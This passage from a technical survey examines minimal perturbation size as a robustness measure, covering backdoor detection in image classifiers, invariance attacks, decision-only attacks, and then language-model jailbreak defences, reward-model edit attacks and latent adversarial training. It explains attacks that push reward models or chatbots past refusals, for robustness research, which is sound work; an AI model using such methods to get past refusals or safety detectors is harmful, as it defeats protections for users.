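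DAFA raises worst-class accuracy by 9 points and lowers average accuracy by less than 1 point. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CODAT raises worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points but lowers average robust accuracy by 0.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Compared with TRADES, it raises worst-class accuracy by only 7.8 points and lowers average robust accuracy by 3 points. CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT may be chance, since worst-class accuracy varied by about a point between training runs in Lee and colleagues' tests.

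None of these methods makes the classes close to equally robust. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%, a difference of one picture, since each class has 100 test pictures. These figures are robust accuracies at one perturbation budget, so they don't measure how much the distances in the weak classes changed.

### Using class distances to find backdoors

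Distances between classes can also reveal tampering. A backdoor is a hidden rule, trained into a network by an attacker, that gives any picture containing a certain pattern, the trigger, a label the attacker chose. The network classifies other pictures normally, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find it. If a small trigger sends every picture to one label, the smallest pattern that does so cannot be larger than the trigger.

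The pattern has a colour Δ for each pixel and a mask m, with values from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it), so the altered picture is (1 − m)x + mΔ. The method has three steps:

1. For each label, search for a pattern that sends over 99% of clean pictures to that label, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values.
2. Take that sum, the mask's ℓ1 norm, as the size of the pattern.
3. Flag any label whose pattern is unusually small compared with the others.

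Step 3 uses the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose seven labels have pattern sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90 and 95. The median is 75, and the median distance from it is 15. Multiplying 15 by 1.4826 gives about 22, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The size of 12 is 63 below the median, so its anomaly index is 63/22 ≈ 2.8. Wang and colleagues flag small patterns with an index above 2.

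In the tests, all six networks with a backdoor had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had one below 2. The search often found a smaller pattern than the attacker's. For one face recognition network, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, but a pattern of size 311 also worked. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 faces. With that many labels and a threshold of 2, about 29 clean labels would be flagged by chance if the sizes followed a normal distribution.

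This search can miss a trigger that works on only one class, because a small pattern need not exist for the other classes. Searching every pair of classes would deal with this, but the 1,283-face network has 1.6 million ordered pairs. Wang and colleagues report 14.6 seconds per search, so searching every pair would take about nine months on one graphics processor.

Other backdoors have no small pattern to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches for fixed pixel patterns miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe backdoors that make a model misclassify only a few chosen pictures, without a trigger.

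Clean networks can also have small patterns. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) found one that made a clean ImageNet network classify over 90% of turtles as birds. It covered the equivalent of about 14×14 pixels in a 224×224 picture, similar in size to patterns in networks with real backdoors. The pattern that made the network classify dogs as cats was larger, although dogs and cats look more alike. *DECK* (2022) reports that clean networks also have whole-image patterns that work as well as planted ones. In TrojAI, a US government competition to detect backdoors, many teams wrongly flagged clean networks for this reason.

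Adversarial training makes these patterns larger, even though it trains on a separate perturbation for each picture. Tao and colleagues measured the smallest pattern that sends 90% of one class to another, averaged over all pairs of classes:

| Dataset and network | Standard | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 53 | 210 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 61 | 189 | 3.1 |
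| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 61 | 201 | 3.3 |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 65 | 90 | 1.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet-32 | 55 | 78 | 1.4 |

Pattern size and minimal perturbation size can change independently. Tao and colleagues took the adversarially trained ResNet-20 and trained it further on patterns that turn one class into another. The average pattern size rose from 210 to 271, but robust accuracy under PGD stayed at about 43%. One pattern has to work on most of a class, so its size is weak evidence of how close the nearest pictures are to the boundary.

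The TrojAI organisers began using adversarial training to suppress natural patterns, but the best detector in a later round still flagged 32 clean networks. After Tao and colleagues gave those networks the extra training, the detector flagged six of them. The test was favourable because they knew which networks were clean and treated only those. A publisher would have to apply the extra training before releasing a network.

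One of the six remaining networks had two classes of road sign that differed only in an arrow at the centre. The extra training raised the size of the smallest pattern that made the network mistake one for the other from 1,842 to 3,964, which was still smaller than a planted trigger at 4,215. When two classes are that similar, a small pattern is not evidence of tampering.

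## When a larger perturbation does not mean a safer model

Two road signs may differ only in an arrow. If a classifier's correct prediction for one sign stays the same under every perturbation as large as that difference, the classifier will misread the other sign. A larger minimal perturbation size is therefore an improvement only up to the point where the perturbation changes what the image shows.

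### Perturbations that change the right answer

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define ε*(x) as the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people would assign to an image x. Suppose an input has two values, and its correct class is A when the first value is below 0.5 and B otherwise. The input (0.4, 0.5) belongs to A, and its ε* is 0.1. A classifier that predicts A everywhere within 0.3 of this input is wrong about (0.6, 0.5), which belongs to B. A classifier that is robust only within 0.1 may still be wrong about (0.4, 0.9), which belongs to A. No single radius rules out both errors, because the norm treats changes to either value the same way, while the correct class depends only on the first.

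Ordinary adversarial examples change the model's prediction but not the right answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study the reverse case, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. These are pictures altered so that the right answer changes but the prediction stays the same.

A digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is very robust in ℓ∞ but still easy to fool. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an attacker has to change a pixel by almost 0.5 to affect the rounded image. But if someone adds the strokes that turn a "1" into a "4" in a grey of 0.49, a person sees a 4, while the network still receives a 1 after rounding.

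The same classifier can be too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier predicts which sphere a point is on, but it calculates the point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of test points right. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting more of its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates, which leaves the prediction the same. A search for ordinary adversarial examples finds only the first kind of error.

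Both papers tested real digit classifiers with an attack that needs no access to the model. It finds the training picture of a different digit that is closest to the original, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changes the original towards it. People then label the result. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. They also made some pictures by hand.

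| Pictures | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ℓ0 attack | 55% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ by hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ by hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

The ℓ0 attack changed about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels on average. Jacobsen and colleagues found that robust models agreed with the human label less than 5% of the time on images from successful ℓ∞ attacks. Standard models agreed more often, and more robust models disagreed with people more often.

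Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model that, for 87% of the MNIST test pictures, provably predicts the original label under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered pictures and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are close to the shares of pictures that people still gave the original label, 63% and 12%, because the model kept that label almost every time, as the proof requires.

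The distance between classes in a dataset doesn't show how large a perturbation can be before it changes a picture's meaning, because the nearest picture with a different meaning is usually not in the dataset. Risse and colleagues measured a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.88 between MNIST digits of different classes, so a perfectly accurate classifier could be robust up to 0.44 on every picture in the dataset. Yet perturbations of 0.3 were enough to change the labels people gave to some pictures.

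The best reply is that MNIST is an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models were robust to large perturbations, and they expect the problem to appear on other datasets once models become that robust. A perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of the MNIST budget. There is little reason to think that perturbations this small change the meaning of many CIFAR-10 images, though neither study asked people to check.

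### Distances larger than they need to be

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary further from some pictures than the intended budget requires. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, credit this observation to Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli and link it to the loss of clean accuracy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with increasing budgets. With each increase, clean accuracy fell further, and robust accuracy rose by less each time.

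They blame the use of one budget for every picture. For a picture near the boundary, a large perturbation ends up among unmodified pictures of another class, and training then moves the boundary past those pictures. Their remedy resembles MMA training in giving each picture its own budget. It measures distances with DeepFool on a model trained at 8/255 and divides the correctly classified pictures into three groups:

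- The 40% with the smallest distances get the largest distance in their group as their budget.
- The next 30% get their group's average.
- The 30% with the largest distances get the smallest distance in their group.

Misclassified pictures get a budget of zero. If the groups cover distances of 0 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 30 steps of 1/255, the budgets are 6, about 9 and 12. A picture 30 steps from the boundary therefore gets a budget of only 12.

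Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than other methods with competitive robust accuracy. But they also changed the loss and kept the network's logits close to those of a less robust model, so the result does not isolate the effect of excess distance.

Reducing excess distance can lower a model's score even if it improves the model. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed their training method to reduce this distance. In the ranking by Scionis and colleagues, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's ℓ∞ model has 57.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly the same as the 57.9% of a model from Chen and Lee. Its Defense Optimality Index, which rises with the mean distance, is 70.7%, compared with 74.5% for Chen and Lee's model. The two models differ in other ways too, but a method that removes distance beyond the budget should produce this pattern. Removing that distance does not harm a user who cares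 only about attacks up to 8/255.

### Judging a distance against the gap between classes

A perturbation of size 0.1 may be large when two classes are 0.3 apart and small when they are 3 apart. Fawzi and colleagues therefore compared the average perturbation size with the average distance from a training picture to the nearest training picture of the other class. They scaled every picture to an ℓ2 length of 1.

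| Classifier | Digits 4 and 5 (gap 0.72) | Airplanes and automobiles (gap 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Radial basis function, wide | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Radial basis function, narrow | 0.32 | 0.06 |

A boundary halfway between neighbouring pictures would give distances of roughly 0.36 for the digits and 0.20 for the photographs. The best digit classifier comes close to 0.36, while the best photograph classifier reaches less than a third of 0.20. Comparing classifiers with these distances makes results on different datasets easier to interpret. But the MNIST experiments above show that pictures with a different meaning can lie much closer than any in the dataset, so these distances are too large to use as targets.

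Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, start from a related problem. Some pictures really do lie near the border between two classes, and no good classifier can give them a large distance. An average therefore depends on how many such pictures the test set contains. They divide each distance by a function of the picture's cross-entropy loss ℓ, so that hard pictures don't need large distances:

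$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i)}{g(\ell_i)},\qquad g(\ell)=-\log\left(e^{\ell}-1\right).$$

With two classes, g(ℓ) is the gap between the two class scores. For the earlier linear classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the input (0.5, 0.5) has a gap of 1.5 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. The input (0.5, 1) has a gap of 3.5 and a distance of 0.7. The ratio of distance to gap is 0.2 for both inputs, so the score doesn't depend on which inputs the evaluator picks. Giraudon and colleagues argue that the relation holds approximately for deep networks.

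The weakness is that the model's own loss defines which pictures are hard. Multiplying the model's scores by ten lowers the ratio from 0.2 to 0.02 without moving the boundary. With more than two classes, g is also zero when the correct class has a probability of exactly one half, even if the picture is some distance from the boundary. Neither proposal measures ε*, which depends on what people see in the picture.

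### Perturbation size and the attacker's effort

Minimal perturbation size measures robustness against an attacker who finds the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. But many real attackers can only submit images and see the predicted label. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) argues that adversarial training helps less against these attackers because it makes the decision boundary flatter.

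A typical decision-only attack starts from any picture that the model misclassifies and moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary. It then submits slightly altered copies of the boundary picture to the model. The model's labels show which side of the boundary each copy is on, and the attacker uses them to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Moving the original picture in that direction gives a smaller perturbation.

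The perpendicular to a flat boundary has the same direction everywhere, so an estimate of it at any boundary point also gives the direction of the shortest route from the original picture. On a curved boundary the perpendicular changes from point to point, so the estimate can be misleading. In the earlier example with the score x₁² + x₂ − 0.5, the perpendicular is (1, 1) at the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.25), but (0.2, 1) at another, (0.1, 0.49).

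Rahmati and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. For DeepFool, which has full access to the model, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of about 17. Three decision-only attacks gave smaller factors, and the factor grew as the attacks made more queries. (The factor of 17 is itself specific to these models and pictures. DeepFool gave a factor of 4.4 in the ImageNet comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues.)

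A smaller factor can come from an attack overshooting the boundary, even if flatness didn't help the attacker. Suppose the true distances are 0.2 and 3.6, and an attacker with few queries overshoots both by 4. The perturbations are then 4.2 and 7.6, and the ratio falls from 18 to 1.8 with no change in either boundary. An attack that overshoots like this understates the gain from adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was also safer than the standard one against every attack in the study, because fooling it still took larger perturbations at the same number of queries.

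Comparing two of the attacks gives better evidence for the effect of flatness. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, and HopSkipJump needed perturbations of about the same size on the standard network, but GeoDA needed much smaller ones than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained network. Flatness also reduced the number of steps taken by DeepFool, which has full access to the network. Its median fell from four steps on the standard network to two on the adversarially trained one, and its longest run fell from 15 steps to four.

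Fooling a model can therefore require a larger perturbation that takes less effort to find. When an attacker is limited by the number of queries and not by how visible the perturbation is, the useful measurement is the size of the perturbation the attacker can find with a given number of queries.

### How many perturbations succeed

Perturbation size measures only the distance to a model's nearest failure. Two models can have the same distance even if one fails only at that point and the other fails in almost every direction slightly farther out. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) describes a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every picture. Robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence.

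Adversarial sparsity is a proposed measure of how rare successful perturbations are. In ℓ2, the evaluator picks a random direction and finds the smallest angle from it at which a perturbation of full length succeeds. In ℓ∞, the evaluator moves every pixel value up or down at random by the full budget, then puts the values in a random order. The attack may reverse changes only among the first m values, and the evaluator finds the smallest m that lets it succeed. In both cases, the evaluator averages the result over 100 random starts, and a larger average means that successful perturbations are rarer.

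Freeing m values gives the attacker 2ᵐ combinations to choose from. If successful combinations were scattered at random, needing 57 free values would mean that about one combination in 2⁵⁷ succeeds, and each additional value would halve that share. Real adversarial perturbations are not scattered at random, so this is only a rough guide. These are results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Values to free |
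|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0% | 57 |
| With JPEG compression | 0% | 81 |
| With spatial smoothing | 0% | 78 |
| Trained on collages of cropped pictures (RICAP) | 0% | 105 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 47.2% | 277 |
| Rebuffi, adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 | 65.8% | 202 |

The first four models all have a robust accuracy of zero, but successful perturbations are rarer for three of them than for the plain standard model. Under the ℓ2 norm, compression and smoothing did not make successful perturbations rarer, so the partial protection they give depends on the norm.

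Rebuffi's model has much higher robust accuracy than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 but lower sparsity. The lower sparsity does not show that it fails in more ways, because Olivier and Raj average only over pictures on which an attack succeeds. If better training makes one of those pictures fully robust, it is no longer counted, and the average can drop although no picture has become easier to attack. Bastani and colleagues' severity measure can drop for the same reason.

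An attacker with full access needs only one perturbation, so how many others exist hardly matters. The number matters more when something restricts the attacker's choice, such as a camera that blurs fine detail. Olivier and Raj recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main measure for strong defences and using sparsity during research, for example to see whether a defence with 0% robust accuracy has any effect.

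### Pictures slightly unlike the test set

Evaluators usually measure perturbation sizes on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits before attacking them. They used pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5 and replaced each picture x with αx + β, where α sets the contrast and β shifts the brightness. They tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Lowering the contrast also brings the digits closer together, so Zhang and colleagues reduced the attacker's budget to 0.3α.

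| α | β | Largest pixel change | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

The third row describes a digit on a background that is 10% grey instead of black. People read it easily and the model classifies it as accurately as before, but attacks within the budget now succeed on most pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar change raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 56%. Measured in the network's internal features, the altered pictures were hardly farther from the training data than the originals, so a filter based on that distance would not catch them.

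Zhang and colleagues concede that the attack lies outside the threat model of adversarial training. Geometry also limits how much the attack can reduce the distance to the nearest error. If no error lies within 0.3 of the original digit, and the altered digit is 0.1 away from the original, then no error lies within 0.2 of the altered digit. The attacker in the third row has a budget of 0.27, so most of the distances must have dropped from just over 0.3 to between 0.2 and 0.27. A fixed budget makes this modest drop look like a collapse because so many of the distances started only slightly above the budget.

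Distances at test pictures are thus a fair guide to distances at very similar pictures, with an error no larger than the difference between the two pictures. They give no guarantee for pictures that differ more. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on test pictures that were farther from the training set in the network's features. This correlation is weaker evidence than the contrast experiment, because unusual pictures may be harder to classify anyway.

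### What norms leave out

Two changes to an image can have the same norm but look very different to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise, because in a 224×224 picture it changes each colour value by only about 12 of the 255 brightness steps, which looks like grain.

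Harmless changes can also be very large. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 is a change of about 5.5 in ℓ2, eleven times the usual budget. Moving a white digit one pixel to the left on a black background changes some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ change possible. A sticker in the corner of a photograph has the same ℓ∞ size, even if it covers only a few pixels. A model's minimal perturbation size in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 is therefore poor evidence of how it responds to rotations, lighting or stickers. The ranking by Scionis and colleagues leaves out patches and changes of meaning, although they note that evaluators could add any attack that returns a distance for each picture. Robustness may not even carry over from one norm to another, as the CIFAR-10 results above showed.

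A better distance would not fully solve the problem. Suppose some distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. A program could then classify any picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

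### Models that can refuse to answer

A model that rejects suspicious pictures can be safe even if a tiny perturbation changes its top class. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains a network to give low confidence on adversarial examples, so that the system can reject them. Suppose a very small perturbation leaves a cat picture with probabilities of 12% for "dog", 11% for "cat" and just under 10% for each of the other eight classes. This counts as a success for a minimum-norm attack, even though a system that requires 50% confidence would return no label.

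The Stutz model comes last of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in all four norms in the July 2026 ranking. Its Defense Optimality Index is between 1.2% and 1.5% in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and 8.4% in ℓ0. Its robust accuracy is 0% in the three norms that AutoAttack covers. The model was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, so 1.3% in ℓ∞ would be a very poor result if the aim had been to keep the top class unchanged. But the model is supposed to protect against attacks by rejecting inputs, and the ranking doesn't test this. Scionis and colleagues give the model no option to reject and count any wrong top class as a success for the attacker.

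A suitable distance for such a system would count only confident errors. With p_c for the probability of class c and τ for the confidence threshold, it is

$$r_\tau(x)=\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c p_c(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad \max_c p_c(x+\delta)\ge\tau.$$

If a system rejects pictures it isn't confident about, the distance to the nearest confident error is never smaller than the distance to the nearest error of any kind. The evaluator also has to report how many unmodified pictures the system rejects, since a system that rejects everything has an infinite distance. The attack has to keep searching past wrong labels that the system rejects, because a search that stops at the first wrong label can miss a confident error farther away.

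Stutz and colleagues adapted seven attacks to maximise confidence directly, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations. They report better accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, and better robustness to larger ℓ∞ perturbations, other norms and altered picture frames. This is a much more relevant test of their model than the ranking, but it depends on the attacks being strong enough, and gradient-based attacks have little gradient to follow where a network's probabilities are nearly equal over a wide region. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering may also need just a tiny perturbation to trigger rejection, a weakness that the ordinary distance does detect.

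### A test that a robust model should still pass

Most of these objections concern what a large distance proves, and they weaken the case for treating a small distance as evidence of a fault much less. If an attack finds an error at a distance below ε*(x), people still give the picture its original label, so the model is wrong, however badly the norm matches human vision in general. The norm only has to be reliable for small perturbations, and at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets it probably is. Carlini and colleagues gave this reason for testing within norm budgets at all, and even Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness in a norm "a useful benchmark task". For a model that can reject pictures, the same argument applies to confident errors rather than all errors.

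Distance can also reveal that an accurate classifier relies on poor features. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with 2×2-pixel pictures, where one class has a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also 0.05 brighter in the first class and 0.05 darker in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness and a quadratic one that detects the line's direction both classify every picture correctly. The average ℓ2 distance is 0.1 for the linear classifier and 0.71 for the quadratic one, which uses the feature a person would use.

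Current models are still far from passing the test. Even the best CIFAR-10 models in the 2026 ranking misclassify almost a third of the images, either unaltered or after a change of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel value.

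## Perturbation size in language models

Perturbation size is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. The number of changed tokens doesn't reliably measure the change in meaning, since adding "not" reverses what a sentence says and a paraphrase may replace almost every token while preserving the meaning.

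Researchers either count edits to the text or add continuous perturbations to the numbers the model computes from it. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer then turns these lists into new ones, called activations. Embeddings and activations can change by any amount, so the norms used for images apply to them too.

What counts as an error also depends on the model. For a classifier, it is still a wrong label, but for a chatbot, it is usually a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. A prompt that produces such an answer is called a jailbreak.

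### Counting edits

The simplest measure counts the tokens that differ, which is ℓ0 applied to tokens. It works for replacements but not for insertions, since one extra word at the start shifts every later token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that edits to characters and words can also change how the text splits into tokens.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) counted the edits needed to mislead a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. They edited a bad answer step by step until the model scored it above a good one. The table gives the average number of steps, with the success rate in parentheses.

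| Adversarial training | Simple typing edits | Token swaps chosen by gradient | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 (93%) | 94 (95%) | 49 (99%) |
| On perturbed embeddings | 148 (89%) | 123 (93%) | 66 (98%) |
| On typing edits | 256 (67%) | 176 (88%) | 71 (96%) |
| On several attacks together | 276 (63%) | 272 (65%) | 83 (97%) |

Like the distances found by attacks on images, each successful count is only an upper limit on the number needed. Failed searches count as 512 steps, the maximum allowed, so the true averages for this search would be higher, especially in the last row. The counts measure how hard it is to push the score up rather than how well the attack is hidden, since a reader would notice nearly a hundred edits.

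Researchers can also prove lower limits on the number of tokens an attacker must change. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply randomized smoothing to safety detectors, which label requests as harmful or safe. Suppose the smoothing hides each token with probability 0.9, and the detector flags 95% of the partly hidden copies of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces two tokens, both are hidden in 81% of the copies, and the replacement has no effect on those copies. The detector therefore still flags at least 95 − 19 = 76% of the copies. With five replacements the guarantee is 54%, and with six it drops below half, so the certified radius is five tokens.

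A GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens when tokens were randomly replaced instead of hidden. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 tokens, but only against an attacker confined to a padded region at the end of the prompt. Both radii are much smaller than the 20 tokens that Chen and colleagues let their own attack add. Several randomised defences still had over 60% robustness against that attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to randomness obstructing the attack's search, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

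### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Gradients cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. Perturbing embeddings avoids this problem. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Miyato and colleagues.

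Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted it to chatbots. Their method, CAT, uses the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker aims for a particular harmful answer:

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, and look up the embeddings of the request.
2. Over ten gradient steps, find a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes ŷ more likely. Each token's perturbation has an ℓ2 limit of 5% to 10% of the model's average embedding length.
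3. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under this perturbation.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The loss in step 3 has a "toward" term and an "away" term:

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta).$$

If the refusal has probability 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5, the loss is 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If the refusal rises to 0.6 and the harmful answer falls to 0.1, the loss is −1.79. The away term falls without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs beyond which further improvement hardly lowers the loss.

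Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. They do this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at prompt positions. Each layer has its own ℓ2 limit, which they chose by trying several values. The attacker minimises the same kind of toward-and-away loss, but toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal. The model then trains on the original loss with the perturbations in place. Training with an untargeted attacker, which only makes the desired answer less likely, worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

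### Results with continuous attacks

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of matched models. Elimadi started from GPT-2, a small language model, and trained a standard copy and several adversarially trained copies on the same billion tokens. The training perturbations for the most robust copy were up to 10% of the average embedding length. A ten-step embedding attack raised the standard copy's loss by 1.64 and the most robust copy's by 0.36. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell to about 19% of its original value in the standard copy and 70% in the robust one.

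The losses from the one-step and ten-step attacks differed by 0.91 on the standard copy and by 0.04 on the robust one. The smaller gap suggests that the robust copy has a flatter loss, as in image networks. Both copies kept over 99% accuracy on a task about names, but the robust copy's score on a task about years fell from 0.67 to 0.44.

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, attacked the embeddings of whole requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 95% of requests with the released model and 49% after their own adversarial training, which alternately trains early layers to restore harmful answers and middle layers to block them. The attack ignores every gradient entry below a small threshold, because without that restriction it nearly always succeeded against every defence, but it doesn't limit the perturbation's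 norm. A model could therefore look more robust because its gradients are smaller, as in gradient masking, so the drop to 49% is weak evidence that successful perturbations became larger or rarer.

Easley and Farquhar considered limiting perturbation size but gave up the idea because successful attacks left the length of the embeddings almost unchanged and kept their cosine with the originals close to 1. But perturbations with cosines this close to 1 can still differ meaningfully in size. If the lengths are equal, a cosine of 0.995 means the perturbation is 10% as long as the embedding, and a cosine of 0.9998 means it is 2% as long. The perturbation budgets of Xhonneux and colleagues lie in this range.

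No published study appears to compare the minimal embedding or activation norms of a standard language model with those of an adversarially trained version of it. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring such a norm in *Genesis Steering*. They push the activations at one layer along a fixed unit vector and record the smallest whole-number multiple of that vector that turns a refusal into an answer or the reverse. This multiple is only an upper limit on the minimal norm, because a different direction might need a smaller push. The study also doesn't include an adversarially trained version of either of its two models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) gives the exact distance to the boundary of a linear detector that reads one layer, but not the distance to a harmful answer from the model.

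### Why raw norms cannot be compared

Even a perfect search for the smallest activation perturbation would leave a more basic problem. Suppose one layer outputs h and the next computes Wh + b. Multiply the first layer's output by a positive number c and divide the next layer's weights W by c. The model computes exactly the same function, and for any perturbation δ,

$$\frac{W}{c}\,(c\,h+c\,\delta)+b=W(h+\delta)+b.$$

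A perturbation of cδ in the rescaled model thus has the same effect as δ in the original, so the smallest successful perturbation is c times as large.

Suppose the earlier linear example is the last step of a network, with activations (0.5, 0.5), weights (3, 4) and b = −2. The score is 1.5 and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.3. With c = 10, the activations are (5, 5) and the weights are (0.3, 0.4). The score is still 1.5, but the distance is now 1.5/0.5 = 3. An evaluator who compared raw norms would report that the second model is ten times as robust as the first, even though the two give identical answers to every prompt. Image perturbations measured in pixels don't have this problem, because the pixel scale is fixed outside the network.

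Norms therefore cannot be compared between layers or models without normalisation. Some training recipes still use one unnormalised limit in several places. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 at four depths in three model families, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers. The same radius can allow a strong attack in one place and a weak one in another. With an unnormalised limit, a model can also reduce the effect of the perturbations by enlarging its activations.

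The usual remedy is to divide the perturbation size by the typical length of the embeddings or activations. Elimadi and Xhonneux et al. do this for embeddings, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does it for the residual stream at each layer. In the example, the relative distance is 0.42 both before and after rescaling.

Dividing by length corrects only for a uniform change of scale. Multiplying only the first activation by ten and dividing its weight by ten again leaves the function unchanged, but reduces the relative distance from 0.42 to 0.07. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction, would stay the same. Bodin and colleagues use it to describe how activations are distributed, but measure their perturbations in Euclidean length.

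Normalisation can also create a false difference. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared two places in one model where the typical activation lengths were 0.79 and 22.0, so a push of the same relative size was 27.9 times longer in the second. The two places seemed to respond differently, but pushes of equal absolute length in the same direction had matching effects.

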